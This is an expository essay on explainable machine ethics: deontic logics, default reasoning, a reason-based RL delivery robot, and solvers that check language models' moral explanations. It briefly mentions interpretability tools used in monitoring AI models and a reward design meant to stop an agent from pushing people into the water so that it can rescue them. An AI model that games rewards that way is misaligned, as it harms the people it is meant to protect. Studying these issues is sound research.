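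A developer can then approximate, for example by considering only the most likely combinations, but this reduces fidelity. In the driving scene, a system that kept only the most likely combination, a red light and no pedestrian, would count 0.72 of the 0.92 in favour of stopping and miss every combination with a person in the road. Its trace should list the combinations it left out.

A language model's computation can be measured in tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes. When models searched the statutes themselves, Qwen3.5-122B used an average of 401,000 tokens per case, about four times as many as the leading models. It was still less accurate on the tax amounts than when it answered directly.

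None of this explains how the network arrived at its concepts. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain that by working out the algorithm the network has learned. One obstacle, as Sawant and Krejčí explain, is that networks represent more features than they have units, so a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. A researcher can often detect information in a network without learning whether the network uses it.

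The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain everything a model does. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic over the year to December 2026, after a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Anthropic's team has had more success with tools that translate a network's internal activity into text. The company already bases some of its monitoring on these tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Such translations are post-hoc explanations, so a clinic that used one to explain why its network had detected "harm" would need to test its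 fidelity too, especially on the rare cases where harm decides the outcome.

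## Representing obligations, exceptions and conflicting reasons

Most of the rules so far have been plain if-then statements, such as "if there is a pedestrian, the car stops". Moral rules are harder to write down because people can break them or make exceptions to them, and because two rules can conflict. With a richer logic, a system can record in its trace when any of this happens.

### What plain rules leave out

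Suppose a car drives over a crossing while a pedestrian is on it. The statement "if there is a pedestrian, the car stops" is now false, and a solver given both the statement and the facts will derive a contradiction. The duty to stop still applies, which is why the driving was wrong. A moral rule therefore has to express what ought to happen, which may differ from what does.

Exceptions are also hard to represent in classical logic, because a new fact never cancels a conclusion. If the clinic's rule is "if the patient consents, release her record", then consent is enough whatever else is true. If the clinic adds "if the release would harm her, do not release it", the two rules contradict each other when a patient consents to a harmful release. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the solver could then derive any conclusion, including that the clinic should publish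 the record.

Dyoub and colleagues describe ethical rules as default rules, which tolerate exceptions, and recommend logics in which new information can cancel a conclusion. In answer set programming, a form of logic programming with this property, the clinic could write:

release ← consent, not harm

Here "not harm" means that the program cannot establish any harm and so assumes there is none. The trace should include this assumption, because the program also makes it when the network has failed to detect a harm. The rule avoids the contradiction but leaves the trace incomplete. When the clinic refuses to release the record of a patient who has consented, the trace shows only that the release would harm her and omits that her consent was a reason to release it.

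Some designers remove conflicts between rules. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, check a set of ethical rules for structural errors such as gaps, loops and inconsistencies. If two chains of rules lead from the same conditions to opposite conclusions, their method treats this as a fault and removes the inconsistent rule. This is sensible when the clash is a drafting mistake, but not when both rules express genuine duties. For example, the duty to rescue a drowning person can clash with the duty not to push anyone into the water. Deleting the second duty would leave a robot free to push people in even when nobody is drowning.

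### Obligation and permission

Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, describe three versions of deontic logic for use with solvers. The simplest is KD, which has one basic operator, O. "O(stop)" means that the car ought to stop. The other notions follow from it:

- P(stop), "the car may stop", means that it is not obligatory for the car not to stop: ¬O(¬stop).
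- A prohibition on stopping is an obligation not to stop: O(¬stop).

The logic is named after two axioms, K and D. Under axiom K, if it ought to be that A implies B, and it ought to be that A, then it ought to be that B. Axiom D is O(A) → P(A), so whatever is obligatory is also permitted.

KD interprets these formulas through possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A world is acceptable if everyone in it does what they should. O(A) is true if A holds in every acceptable world, and P(A) is true if A holds in at least one. Axiom D means that there is always at least one acceptable world.

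In KD, "O(stop)" and "the car did not stop" can both be true, so a trace can record a breach, such as a car driving on when it ought to have stopped for a pedestrian. A solver can also derive permissions that nobody wrote down. In an example from Farjami and colleagues, a student is obliged to submit an assignment and is therefore permitted to submit it. First-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", cannot derive this unless an engineer adds the principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted.

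### What to do after breaking an obligation

KD fails when a rule states what to do once someone has broken another rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* (2022) gives everyday examples of such rules, including "If you have hurt your friend, you should apologise to her". The philosopher Roderick Chisholm set out the difficulty in 1963 with four sentences about a man called Jones. They seem perfectly consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. In KD they become:

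1. Jones ought to go to help his neighbours: O(go).
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: O(go → tell).
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬go → O(¬tell).
4. He does not go: ¬go.

Sentences 1 and 2 give O(tell) by axiom K. Sentences 3 and 4 give O(¬tell). By axiom D, O(tell) implies ¬O(¬tell), which contradicts O(¬tell).

Rewriting the sentences does not help. If the second becomes "go → O(tell)", it follows from the fourth, because a plain if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false. If the third becomes "O(¬go → ¬tell)", it follows from the first, because Jones goes in every acceptable world. But "O(¬go → tell)" also follows for the same reason, so the logic no longer distinguishes good advice from bad.

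The source of the trouble is that KD sorts worlds only into acceptable and unacceptable. Once Jones has stayed at home, every world still open to him is unacceptable, and KD cannot express that some are worse than others. The second logic that Farjami and colleagues describe, DDLE, ranks worlds from best to worst. Its operator for conditional obligation, O(B/A), means that B ought to be the case given A. It is true if B holds in all the best worlds among those where A holds. The following ranking makes all four sentences true:

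| Rank | Does Jones go? | Does he tell them he is coming? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no |
| 4 (worst) | no | yes |

In the best world of all, Jones goes to help his neighbours, and in the best world where he goes, he tells them he is coming. In the best world where he does not go, he does not tell them, so they do not wait for help that isn't coming. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) also shows that, in a related logic, Chisholm's sentences are consistent once conditional obligation replaces the plain if-then.

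Ranking possible worlds from best to worst also allows for exceptions. "The record should be released if there is consent" and "it should not be released if there is consent but release would cause harm" can both be true, because the best worlds with consent may be ones where the release harms nobody.

DDLE contains both "Jones ought to tell them", which holds in the best world of all, and "given that he does not go, he ought not to tell them", but it does not settle which of these should guide him now. The third logic, DDL_CJ, named after José Carmo and Andrew Jones, distinguishes primary obligations, which are what ideally ought to be the case, from actual obligations, which are what ought to be the case given a violation that has already occurred. It derives actual obligations from only the worlds still open to the person. If Jones can still catch a train, his duty is to catch it, and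 the duty not to announce his visit applies only when he can no longer go.

Suppose the clinic has sent a patient's record to an insurer without her consent, and its rules require it to tell patients about any such disclosure. In DDL_CJ the trace could be:

- The clinic ought to have kept the record private (primary obligation).
- It has sent the record and cannot take it back.
- It ought now to tell the patient (actual obligation).

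This trace records both the breach and the next step, which an auditor needs. *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones* (2020) identifies a clash among the conditions that define this logic, so engineers should check which version their solver uses. Some logicians avoid the puzzle instead by distinguishing the times at which obligations hold. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) avoids it by writing each norm as a constraint in answer set programming that other circumstances can pre-empt.

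### Reasons as rules that can lose

The logics above determine what ought to happen, but a ranking of worlds does not show why one world is better than another. The philosopher John Horty instead starts from reasons, treating a reason as the condition of a default rule and the rule's conclusion as what the reason favours. For example, a person being in the water is a reason to rescue them. W. D. Ross had earlier used the term prima facie duties for duties that can give way to weightier ones. Dyoub and colleagues describe earlier programs, including MedEthEx, that used cases to learn when one action takes precedence over another.

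Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, apply Horty's account to a delivery robot. The robot has to carry a package over a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot walks into someone on the bridge, it may push them in. The theory has three parts:

- W, the known facts. Here someone is on the bridge, someone else is drowning, and the robot cannot both wait and rescue, because the person on the bridge blocks the way.
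- D, the default rules. Rule 1 is "person on the bridge → wait", and rule 2 is "person in the water → rescue".
- <, the priorities. Here rule 2 ranks above rule 1.

A scenario is a set of rules that the robot might accept. To test a scenario, a program checks whether each rule is triggered, conflicted or defeated. A rule is triggered if its condition holds, given the facts and the conclusions of the accepted rules. It is conflicted if those facts and conclusions rule out its conclusion. It is defeated if a triggered rule of higher priority rules out its conclusion. A rule is binding if it is triggered, not conflicted and not defeated. A scenario is proper if it contains exactly the binding rules.

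| Accepted rules | Binding rules | Proper? |
|---|---|---|
| none | rule 2 | no |
| rule 1 (wait) | none, since rule 2 defeats rule 1 and conflicts with it | no |
| rule 2 (rescue) | rule 2 | yes |
| both | none, since the conclusions cannot both hold | no |

Only one scenario is proper, so the robot ought to rescue the drowning person. Without the priority, accepting rule 1 alone and accepting rule 2 alone would both be proper scenarios. One way to read such a tie is that the robot ought to do one or the other, and either choice is justified.

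A reason can be outweighed or undercut, and the difference affects what people are owed afterwards. An outweighed reason still counts but is weaker than an opposing one, while an undercut reason doesn't count at all in the circumstances. Farjami and colleagues illustrate undercutting with a patient who refuses a simple, life-saving treatment while severely confused by a high fever. A refusal is normally a reason not to treat, because people should respect each other's autonomy. This patient isn't competent to decide, so his refusal doesn't express an autonomous choice. The only remaining reason favours treatment, which will save his life.

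One can test whether a reason was outweighed or undercut by imagining the case without the opposing reason. Suppose the treatment would do the patient no good. If his refusal had only been outweighed, it would now be enough to decide against treatment. But the fever undercut his refusal, so it still gives no reason either way, and his doctors would have to rely on something else, perhaps wishes he expressed before the fever.

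The same distinction matters at the clinic. If a patient freely consents to release her record and the clinic refuses because of the harm, the harm outweighed her consent. If she ticked the box only because the receptionist pressured her, the pressure arguably undercut her consent, and the clinic should ask her again without it. If the trace reads "request refused" in both cases, a reader can't tell whether her consent was outweighed or undercut.

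Baum and colleagues' theory has priorities but no separate device for undercutting. A designer could approximate undercutting by narrowing a rule's condition from "the patient refuses" to "the patient competently refuses", so that a confused patient's refusal never triggers the rule. But the trace will then not mention the refusal unless the designer also records which rules came close to applying. A rule about rules, such as "if the patient is not competent, the refusal rule does not apply", is clearer because it appears as a separate line in the trace.

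### One dilemma in five logics

The robot's dilemma shows what each approach contributes when two duties cannot both be met. For DDL_CJ, the table starts after the robot has pushed the person off the bridge, because that logic is designed for situations in which a duty has already been breached.

| Formalism | Trace |
|---|---|
| Plain if-then rules | Someone is on the bridge, so the robot waits. Someone is drowning, so the robot rescues them. It cannot do both. Contradiction. |
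| KD | The robot ought to wait and ought to rescue. No world contains both, so no world is acceptable. This contradicts axiom D. |
| DDLE, with rescue ranked higher | Given one person on the bridge and another drowning, the robot rescues in all the best worlds. It ought to rescue. |
| DDL_CJ, after the push | The robot ought not to have pushed her in. She is now in the water. It ought now to pull her out. |
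| Horty's default rules, with a priority | The person on the bridge is a reason to wait. The drowning person is a reason to rescue. The robot cannot do both, and rescue has priority. It ought to rescue. |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that axiom D rules out explicit moral dilemmas. Some philosophers would welcome this because they think a person never truly has two duties that cannot both be met. For a machine it is inconvenient, because the solver reports an error when the robot most needs guidance. DDLE gives an answer, but its trace shows no reason in favour of waiting. Horty's trace includes that reason, and anyone who thinks the robot should have waited can see from it that the priority is what they should dispute.

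Two conflicting rules may also have no priority between them. Jahn and colleagues describe such a case in a later version of their AI therapist, which now has a rule to report foreseeable harm and a rule to follow a patient's explicit wishes. Both outrank the rule that protects private data, but neither outranks the other. A patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself and asks the therapist not to intervene. The moral module returns two permissible options, to report the risk or to respect his wish. The neural part of the system then chooses between them, for example by estimating how real the danger is. If it decides to call for help, the guard checks the call and can block it if the number does not belong to an emergency service.

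The trace therefore shows why both options were allowed but not why the system picked one, although a life may depend on the choice. A reviewer could add a priority, or consider whether the patient's state of mind undercuts his wish, as the fever undercut the other patient's refusal. If it does, the conflict disappears and the network no longer has to settle it.

### A robot that learns its reasons

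Lisa Dargasz built a working version of the delivery robot for her master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. It runs in a simulated seven-by-seven grid. The robot can move in four directions, stand still, or pull someone out of the water. It starts with no moral rules and learns them from a moral judge, who corrects it case by case.

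At every step, the robot goes through the following procedure:

1. The simulation reports which morally relevant facts hold, namely whether anyone is on the bridge and whether anyone is in the water.
2. The reasoning unit finds the triggered rules and checks whether some next action would comply with all of them. If none would, it records a conflict.
3. It works out the proper scenarios. If there are several, it picks one at random so that the robot does not freeze.
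4. If the accepted duties include a goal, such as a rescue, a neural network trained for that goal takes control. If they include only prohibitions, the network trained to deliver packages stays in control, and a shield blocks any action that a third network rates as too likely to push someone in.

Dargasz separates goals from prohibitions because they constrain the robot differently. A prohibition on pushing usually leaves several actions open, so the robot can continue its delivery, but a duty to rescue someone as fast as possible leaves only the next step of the rescue.

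The judge's feedback consists of a duty and the reason for it. Suppose the robot has learned to rescue people in the water and not to push people off the bridge, but has learned no priority between these rules. It stands on the square above a person on the bridge, and somebody is drowning further down. Moving down is the next step of the rescue, but it is also the only move that could push the person in. The robot happens to pick "do not push" and moves left. The judge responds that it should have rescued, because someone was in the water. If this rule were new, the robot would add it. Since the robot already has the rule, it only gives it priority over the one it acted on. In the next dilemma of this kind, the robot will move down.

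In Dargasz's first test, the judge taught the robot both rules and the priority of rescue within 100 episodes, or runs of the simulation. Over 1,000 further episodes, the robot delivered its package every time. Somebody was in the water in 631 of these episodes, and the robot completed 631 rescues. It pushed people off the bridge 44 times and detected 44 conflicts, which suggests that it broke the prohibition only when the duty to rescue overrode it.

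### Comparison with a reward-based agent

Dargasz compared her robot with an agent trained by multi-objective reinforcement learning, which treats morality as another source of reward. The agent gains points for deliveries and rescues and loses points for pushing people in. A method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculates how much weight the moral points need for the best strategy to put them first. For the first world, the required weight was 3.56, although the thesis gives 3.45 as the weight used in training.

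The table gives results over 1,000 episodes for each test. For the "moved" rows, Dargasz had people fall in from a bridge instead of the shore, without retraining either agent.

| World | Agent | Deliveries | Episodes with someone in the water | Rescues | Pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | Reason-based | 1,000 | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| First world | Reward-based | 1,000 | 874 | 874 | 0 |
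| Two bridges | Reason-based | 1,000 | 537 | 536 | 17 |
| Two bridges | Reward-based | 1,000 | 877 | 877 | 0 |
| Two bridges, danger spot moved | Reason-based | 1,000 | 396 | 99 | 0 |
| Two bridges, danger spot moved | Reward-based | 1,000 | 791 | 61 | 7 |

In the worlds where both agents trained, the reward-based agent did better, rescuing everyone without pushing anybody. It had learned that a drowning person stays afloat long enough for it to wait until the bridge is clear. It had also learned where people fall in, and waited there. The reason-based agent often finished its delivery before anyone fell in, so its lower number of rescues does not mean that it left people to drown.

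Dargasz regards the reward-based agent's success as overfitting, meaning that it relied on peculiarities of the simulation that a real river would not have. The results after the move partly support her, since that agent kept waiting in the wrong place. But her own robot also failed about three quarters of the rescues, because its rescue network had learned the old spot too. It was still easier to repair, because she had to retrain only the rescue network, whereas the reward-based agent needed a new weight and complete retraining. On a larger map with three bridges and four people, her robot completed 568 rescues in 577 episodes with someone in the water. The calculation of the reward-based agent's weight for this map did not finish within two hours.

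The modules are less independent than the design suggests. In another test, a person stood permanently on the left-hand one of two bridges. A delivery network trained without the shield kept trying to cross that bridge, and once the shield was on, it made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes. When Dargasz trained it with the shield active, it learned to use the other bridge and always arrived.

She then moved the person to the right-hand bridge. The guarding network had never been given a case with someone standing there, and it did not detect the danger. The robot pushed someone in 438 times, and its reasoning unit detected no conflicts. A trace of those episodes would have listed "do not push" as a binding duty while the robot was breaking it. The reward-based agent also did badly, pushing someone in 195 times and making only 477 deliveries.

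The words in the rules can also mean different things to the judge and the networks. The judge expected the robot to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the guarding network had learned only to avoid knocking people in, so the robot walked right up to people on the bridge. The judge expected it to rescue whoever fell in first, but the rescue network went to whoever was nearest. This resembles the grounding problem with concepts such as "red light", except that the ambiguous word names an action. Rewards can make the mismatch worse. Dargasz rewarded the rescue network only when nobody was left in the water, because a reward for each rescue could have taught it to push people in so that it could save them.

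### What a fixed priority ignores

The robot's reasoning ignores probabilities. Dargasz tested this by starting 1,000 episodes in the dilemma and making the outcomes random, so that a collision pushed the person in only half the time. The robot reasoned the same way whether the chance of drowning at each step was 10 or 30 per cent. At 10 per cent, it completed 761 rescues and pushed someone in 456 times. At 30 per cent, it completed 413 rescues and pushed someone in 450 times.

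Suppose that the rescue takes two steps, or three if the robot first lets the other person leave the bridge. If the drowning person has a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step, they survive with probability 0.9² = 0.81 if the robot hurries and 0.9³ = 0.73 if it waits. Hurrying improves their chances by 8 percentage points but gives the person on the bridge a 50 per cent chance of ending up in the water. If the risk is 30 per cent a step, the gain is about 15 points. Many people would wait, at least in the first case, but the robot hurries in both.

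Dargasz defends the priority by arguing that her judge does not know these probabilities. She also sees an advantage in ignoring them. An agent that maximises expected reward might suddenly switch from waiting to hurrying when the risk of drowning rises from 10 to 11 per cent, a change too small to matter morally. This is a fair point about thresholds that nobody chose, but she could not test it because the method she compared her robot with does not work in random environments. She accepts that ignoring consequences is a serious limitation, and compares it to the common criticism that following strict moral rules whatever happens can lead to catastrophe.

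One remedy she proposes is to count a duty as fulfilled when the robot performs it well enough, which would leave room to respect other duties along the way. Someone would then have to decide how well is enough, which is a moral choice, like setting the car's braking threshold.

The same rigidity affects the robot's ordinary work. In one test, a person was stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning, and the robot could have taken a slightly longer route to them and delivered its package on the way. It took the direct route because any moral duty overrides the delivery. Dargasz thinks the detour may well be acceptable.

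The other limitations she identifies concern how well the results generalize. The judge in the experiments was a program with fixed rules, so the robot learned a theory that somebody had already written down. Human judges would be less consistent. The simulated world contains only two duties, and its inhabitants follow set paths. The simulation also supplies the morally relevant facts directly, whereas a real robot would need a concept extractor to tell a swimmer from someone drowning.

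### Whether moral judgment can be written down

A more basic objection is that nobody can codify moral judgment. On this view, following any finite set of rules will eventually be wrong in some case, and recognising that case takes judgment that the rules do not contain. Jahn and colleagues partly agree, since they consider an exhaustive set of rules for a therapist infeasible. Moral particularists go further and hold that the same fact can be a reason for an action in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. A promise is normally a reason to do what was promised, but a promise to help with a burglary may not be.

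Defeasible rules don't have to be complete. If a strict rule requires a car to stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light, adding "stop for a cyclist lying in the road" contradicts it. If the rules are defaults, an engineer can keep "if the light is green, proceed" and add the cyclist as a stronger reason to stop. Dargasz argues that learning from cases therefore removes the need to devise a full and correct set of rules in advance. Jahn and colleagues add that reasons usually stay the same across settings. Harm counts against an action in both therapy and transport, for example, and a new setting mostly adds exceptions.

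People who build a delivery robot need only enough exceptions for the situations it will meet and a way to add more, even if, as particularists could argue, the list of exceptions never ends. The reply to particularists is weaker on two other points. First, a robot can learn only rules about facts it can represent. If its vocabulary contains just "person on the bridge" and "person in the water", no feedback can teach it to hurry for someone thrashing about and to wait for someone floating calmly. Second, the published learning procedure adds priorities but never removes one, so a judge who gave both verdicts would end up placing each rule above the other.

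The method also depends on someone noticing the mistake. Until the overseer stepped in, nothing in the AI therapist's trace showed that it lacked a rule about reporting harm. Learning from cases therefore relies on a judge, instead of a rulebook, for the uncodified judgment, and the judge must be present, competent and entitled to decide. Dargasz leaves open who the judge should be, but she warns against simply adopting public opinion and suggests involving ethicists and starting the robot with a few widely accepted reasons.

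## Checking a language model's moral explanation with a theorem prover

Dargasz's robot gets its moral reasons from a judge, one correction at a time. A language model can write moral reasons for almost any case without a judge, but those reasons may not support its verdict. Researchers have therefore connected language models to solvers that try to prove the moral conclusion from the model's explanation. If the proof fails, the program sends the failed step back to the model, which adds or rewrites a premise, and the solver tries again.

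### A proof about a frog

*Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) introduces Logic-Explainer, an early system of this kind built around GPT-3.5-turbo. Newer models have long overtaken GPT-3.5, but the system still shows the loop clearly. It receives a short statement of wrongdoing, such as "I crushed the frog", and has to name which of six norms the act violates (care, fairness, authority, sanctity, loyalty or liberty) and explain why.

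A program first labels the parts of the sentence. The agent is "I", the action is "crushed", and the patient, meaning whatever the action affects, is "the frog". GPT-3.5 then suggests that the act violates care and offers three facts in support: crushing is compression, compression is a pushing force, and frogs are animals. It also translates these facts into Prolog. The researchers supply the moral rules themselves, including this one:

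violates_care(X, Y) ← physical_harm(X), animal(Y)

The solver works backwards from the conclusion:

1. The goal is to show that the act violates care. The rule splits this into two smaller goals: the action must be physical harm, and the patient must be an animal.
2. The patient is a frog, and frogs are animals, which settles the second goal.
3. None of the facts has "physical harm" as its conclusion, so the solver looks for a similar term. "Crush" has a similarity of 0.672 to "physical harm", "compression" 0.776 and "pushing force" 0.823. The solver picks the highest and treats a pushing force as physical harm.
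4. Compression is a pushing force, crushing is compression, and the action is crushing. This completes the proof.

The solver scores the proof by multiplying the similarities of all its matches. If all the other matches are exact, this proof scores 0.823, far above the required minimum of 0.13.

None of the facts states that crushing a frog harms it. The solver filled that gap by comparing word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from the contexts in which words appear in large collections of text. High similarity means that two terms appear in similar contexts, not that one implies the other. For the statement "I pressed a bandage onto the dog's wound", the model might generate the facts that pressing is compression, that compression is a pushing force and that dogs are animals. The same steps would then prove that bandaging the wound violates care.

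Another proof in the paper is about someone who took their parents' credit cards. One step derives "lifting a credit card without permission" from "their credit cards" because the two phrases have a similarity of 0.81. The step doesn't use the verb, so the solver could make the same derivation if the person had returned the cards. Quan and colleagues chose this kind of matching so that small differences in wording would not make a proof fail. A stricter solver would have needed a premise about harm or permission, which a reader could then have judged.

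### Repairing an explanation

Repairs matter in cases such as "I left from the prison without checking out". GPT-3.5 first wrote that a prison is an institution of authority and that checking out keeps everyone safe. The solver could not prove a violation of authority from this, because no premise classed the act as disobedience. When asked for the missing premises, GPT-3.5 returned a much longer explanation that included one about disobedience, and the solver could then prove the violation. The program then dropped the premises the proof had not used, such as one about the legal powers of prison authorities, leaving three.

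This pruning makes explanations shorter, but it could also remove reasons against the conclusion. If the model had mentioned that the prison was on fire, the program would have deleted the fire as redundant because it would not have helped to prove disobedience. The solver's rules could not have used it anyway, because they cannot express exceptions. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot reason precisely about dilemmas.

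They tested Logic-Explainer on 166 easy and 145 hard statements and compared it with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step in ordinary language before it answers. The table shows the percentage of valid explanations and the F1 scores for naming the same norm as human annotators.

| Method | Valid, easy | Right norm, easy | Valid, hard | Right norm, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
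| Chain-of-thought | 22.9 | 54.5 | 10.3 | 54.1 |
| Logic-Explainer, no repairs | 40.4 | 52.8 | 31.7 | 58.3 |
| Logic-Explainer, one repair | 53.6 | 54.4 | 41.4 | 59.1 |
| Logic-Explainer, three repairs | 65.1 | 57.6 | 55.2 | 58.6 |
| Humans | – | 85.1 | – | 83.4 |

Redundancy also fell. On easy statements, the share of valid explanations containing a premise that the proof did not need fell from 86.6 per cent before any repairs to 4.6 per cent after three. On hard statements it fell from 78.3 to 6.2 per cent. These figures compare Logic-Explainer with its own first attempts, which were redundant more often than chain-of-thought explanations. About two thirds of the valid chain-of-thought explanations were redundant.

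The solver made the explanations much more valid but the verdicts hardly more accurate. On hard statements, three repairs raised validity by 23.5 points and the score for naming the right norm by 0.3. This is partly because the researchers counted an explanation as valid if the norm the solver derived matched the one the model named. After a failed proof, the model could revise either its premises or its choice of norm, so the two norms could end up matching even when both were wrong.

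The low figures for chain-of-thought need careful interpretation too. When people examined a sample of the invalid explanations, they found that about 82 per cent merely lacked a plausible premise. People often leave out obvious premises, so most of these explanations were incomplete rather than confused.

Quan and colleagues later used the loop to build a dataset of explained examples, this time telling the model which norm the annotators had chosen. The solver verified 247 of the 311 explanations (79 per cent) within four rounds, compared with about 60 per cent when the model had to choose the norm itself. Supplying the norm was sensible for building a dataset, but it means that the loop can start from a conclusion and search for premises that yield it, as a person does when rationalising.

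### Choosing the logic

Logic-Explainer has no operators for obligation or permission. Farjami and colleagues kept its loop but let researchers choose the logic. They compared first-order logic with three others: KD, the basic logic of obligation; DDLE, which ranks possible worlds; and DDL_CJ, which separates ideal duties from actual ones.

One theorem prover, Isabelle/HOL, handled all four. Its higher-order logic allows statements about properties and functions as well as individual things, which is enough to define other logics inside it. A formula becomes a function that returns true or false for each possible world, and an obligation becomes a statement about all the acceptable worlds. Before attempting a proof, the program also checks that the premises do not contradict each other, since a contradiction would let it prove anything.

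The researchers wrote a dataset for the comparison, BENR (Bioethical Explanations and Normative Reasoning). Of its 103 cases, 47 are about bioethics, including 13 on euthanasia. The rest test simpler patterns, such as inferring a permission from an obligation. Each case has premises, a conclusion and an explanation that should connect them, and the model could repair the explanation up to three times. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-4o reached a valid explanation.

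| Logic | All 103 cases | Bioethics (47) | Common sense (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 39.8 | 12.8 | 80.0 |
| KD | 77.7 | 76.6 | 50.0 |
| DDLE | 51.5 | 38.3 | 60.0 |
| DDL_CJ | 74.8 | 83.0 | 50.0 |

KD with GPT-4o had the highest overall success rate, 77.67 per cent, but it beat DDL_CJ by only three cases out of 103. On bioethics, DDL_CJ led by three cases with GPT-4o, while KD led with DeepSeek, the other model in the study. The gap between these two logics and first-order logic is much more convincing, because first-order logic succeeded in only 6 of the 47 bioethics cases. First-order logic can represent "is a reason for" as a relation between a fact and an action, but nothing in the logic connects that relation to what anyone ought to do, so the model has to write each connection as a new premise.

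A success in this table is a completed proof. Farjami and colleagues make no claim about which verdicts are morally right.

### The feverish patient

In one BENR case, a feverish patient refuses life-saving treatment, but his refusal is undercut as a reason against treating him because he is not competent to decide. The conclusion to prove is "You ought to give this treatment", and the explanation is that only the reason to treat remains.

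Most people can follow this argument easily, but three of the four logics could not prove it. KD, despite its high overall score, could not represent the internal structure of a sentence such as "the benefit is a reason to treat". It used a single letter for the whole sentence, so the prover could not derive an obligation from it. To connect the two, GPT-4o suggested the rule that you ought to treat when the benefit is the primary consideration and the opposing reason is undercut. A proof using this rule would also need the premise that the benefit is the primary consideration, which the explanation did not contain.

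Only DDL_CJ succeeded. It represented each reason as a conditional obligation, and the repair then added a third:

- O(treat / benefit): given the benefit, you ought to treat.
- O(not treat / refusal): given the refusal, you ought not to treat.
- O(treat / refusal not autonomous): given that the refusal is not autonomous, you ought to treat.

The fever satisfies the condition in the third line, so the prover derives that you ought to treat the patient. GPT-4o had explained in words that the obligation to provide life-saving treatment "takes precedence" when a refusal is not autonomous.

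Farjami and colleagues reasonably present this as the model stretching a logic beyond its usual purpose, but the repair also changed the moral argument. In the original explanation, the refusal was undercut. The repaired version, in which an obligation takes precedence, suggests that the benefit outweighed the refusal. Doctors who read it might think they had overridden the patient's autonomy and owed him an apology.

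The added formula is also too broad. The sentence is about life-saving treatment, but the formula's only condition is that the refusal is not autonomous. If the doctors learned that the treatment would do no good, the formula would still require them to give it. The conclusion follows from the third line and the fact about the fever alone, so it does not depend on the benefit to the patient, even though that benefit appears in the proof.

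### What a proof establishes

Anyone who accepts all the premises of a valid proof must accept its conclusion, so a person who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise. If the patient's daughter thinks the doctors were wrong, she can go through the premises and point to the one about competence.

She may well be right about that line. A high fever does not always make someone incompetent, and perhaps her father understood the risk and refused on religious grounds. If so, the explanation would still be valid, but one of its premises would be false, and the doctors would have treated a competent man against his will. The prover cannot detect this, because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The repair step adds another risk, since the program prompts the model for whatever premise would complete the proof, and a false premise can do that as well as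 a true one. Someone should therefore check the premises added during repair especially carefully, and the trace should mark them.

A solver can also reach the wrong verdict from true facts if the rule is wrong. Logic-Explainer's rule about physical harm to animals makes no exception for a vet who has to break a badly healed bone to set it properly. A solver given the rule and an accurate description of the operation would prove that the vet had violated care.

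Language models seem to find it harder to derive a suitable rule than to apply one. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models on both tasks. In one case, a doctor learns that a terminally ill patient wants help to die. The model must first turn a value, such as sanctity, into a precept (a rule for this situation), and then judge whether an action satisfies it. Qwen 2.5-32B, which had the highest overall score, produced acceptable reasoning 70 per cent of the time when deriving precepts and 97 per cent when applying them. Seventeen of the 18 models did better at applying precepts than at deriving them.

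The size of the gap is uncertain, because the judge was another trained model that agreed with human annotators only 75 per cent of the time on each task. Galatolo and colleagues also left out models trained to reason at length before answering. If the pattern holds for newer models, a theorem prover helps most with the step that language models already handle best. The hard part of the assisted-dying case is deciding whether respect for life forbids helping the patient, and a prover can only work out what follows from that decision.

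### Valid explanations that contradict each other

A proof checks one explanation at a time. A model could argue validly for treating one feverish patient and against treating the next, using premises that cannot all be true. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for such conflicts by translating models' answers into modal logic, the family of logics that deals with necessity, possibility and obligation, and comparing the answers in pairs.

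The researchers used four scenarios and three small open models. In one scenario, a woman with dementia wakes up every morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her he is at the shop. The researchers asked about each scenario in three ways for each of three ethical outlooks: deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules), utilitarianism (which judges them by their effects on overall well-being) and virtue ethics (which focuses on the character of the person acting). They compared answers only when the questions were framed by the same outlook.

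The abstract reports contradiction rates of up to 78 per cent. That maximum comes from the dementia scenario under deontology, where 7 of the 9 pairs of answers conflicted. Across the whole study, the tables show conflicts in 19 of 108 pairs, about 18 per cent, and none in two thirds of the combinations of model, scenario and outlook.

Some of the recorded conflicts are also doubtful. In the dementia case, one answer from Llama-3.1-8B was that the morality of the lie depends on motives and consequences, and another was that it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects. The researchers translated "depends on" as "exactly when", derived that the two conditions must be equivalent, and counted a conflict because they are not. But a thoughtful person could hold both views, so the contradiction comes from the translation.

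The questions sometimes differ in substance. In one version of a scenario about library funding, the question is whether it is right to support small rural branches, where the money will do the most good. Another version includes the claim that spreading the money evenly will reduce total library use. A consistent utilitarian would answer the two differently because the stated consequences differ.

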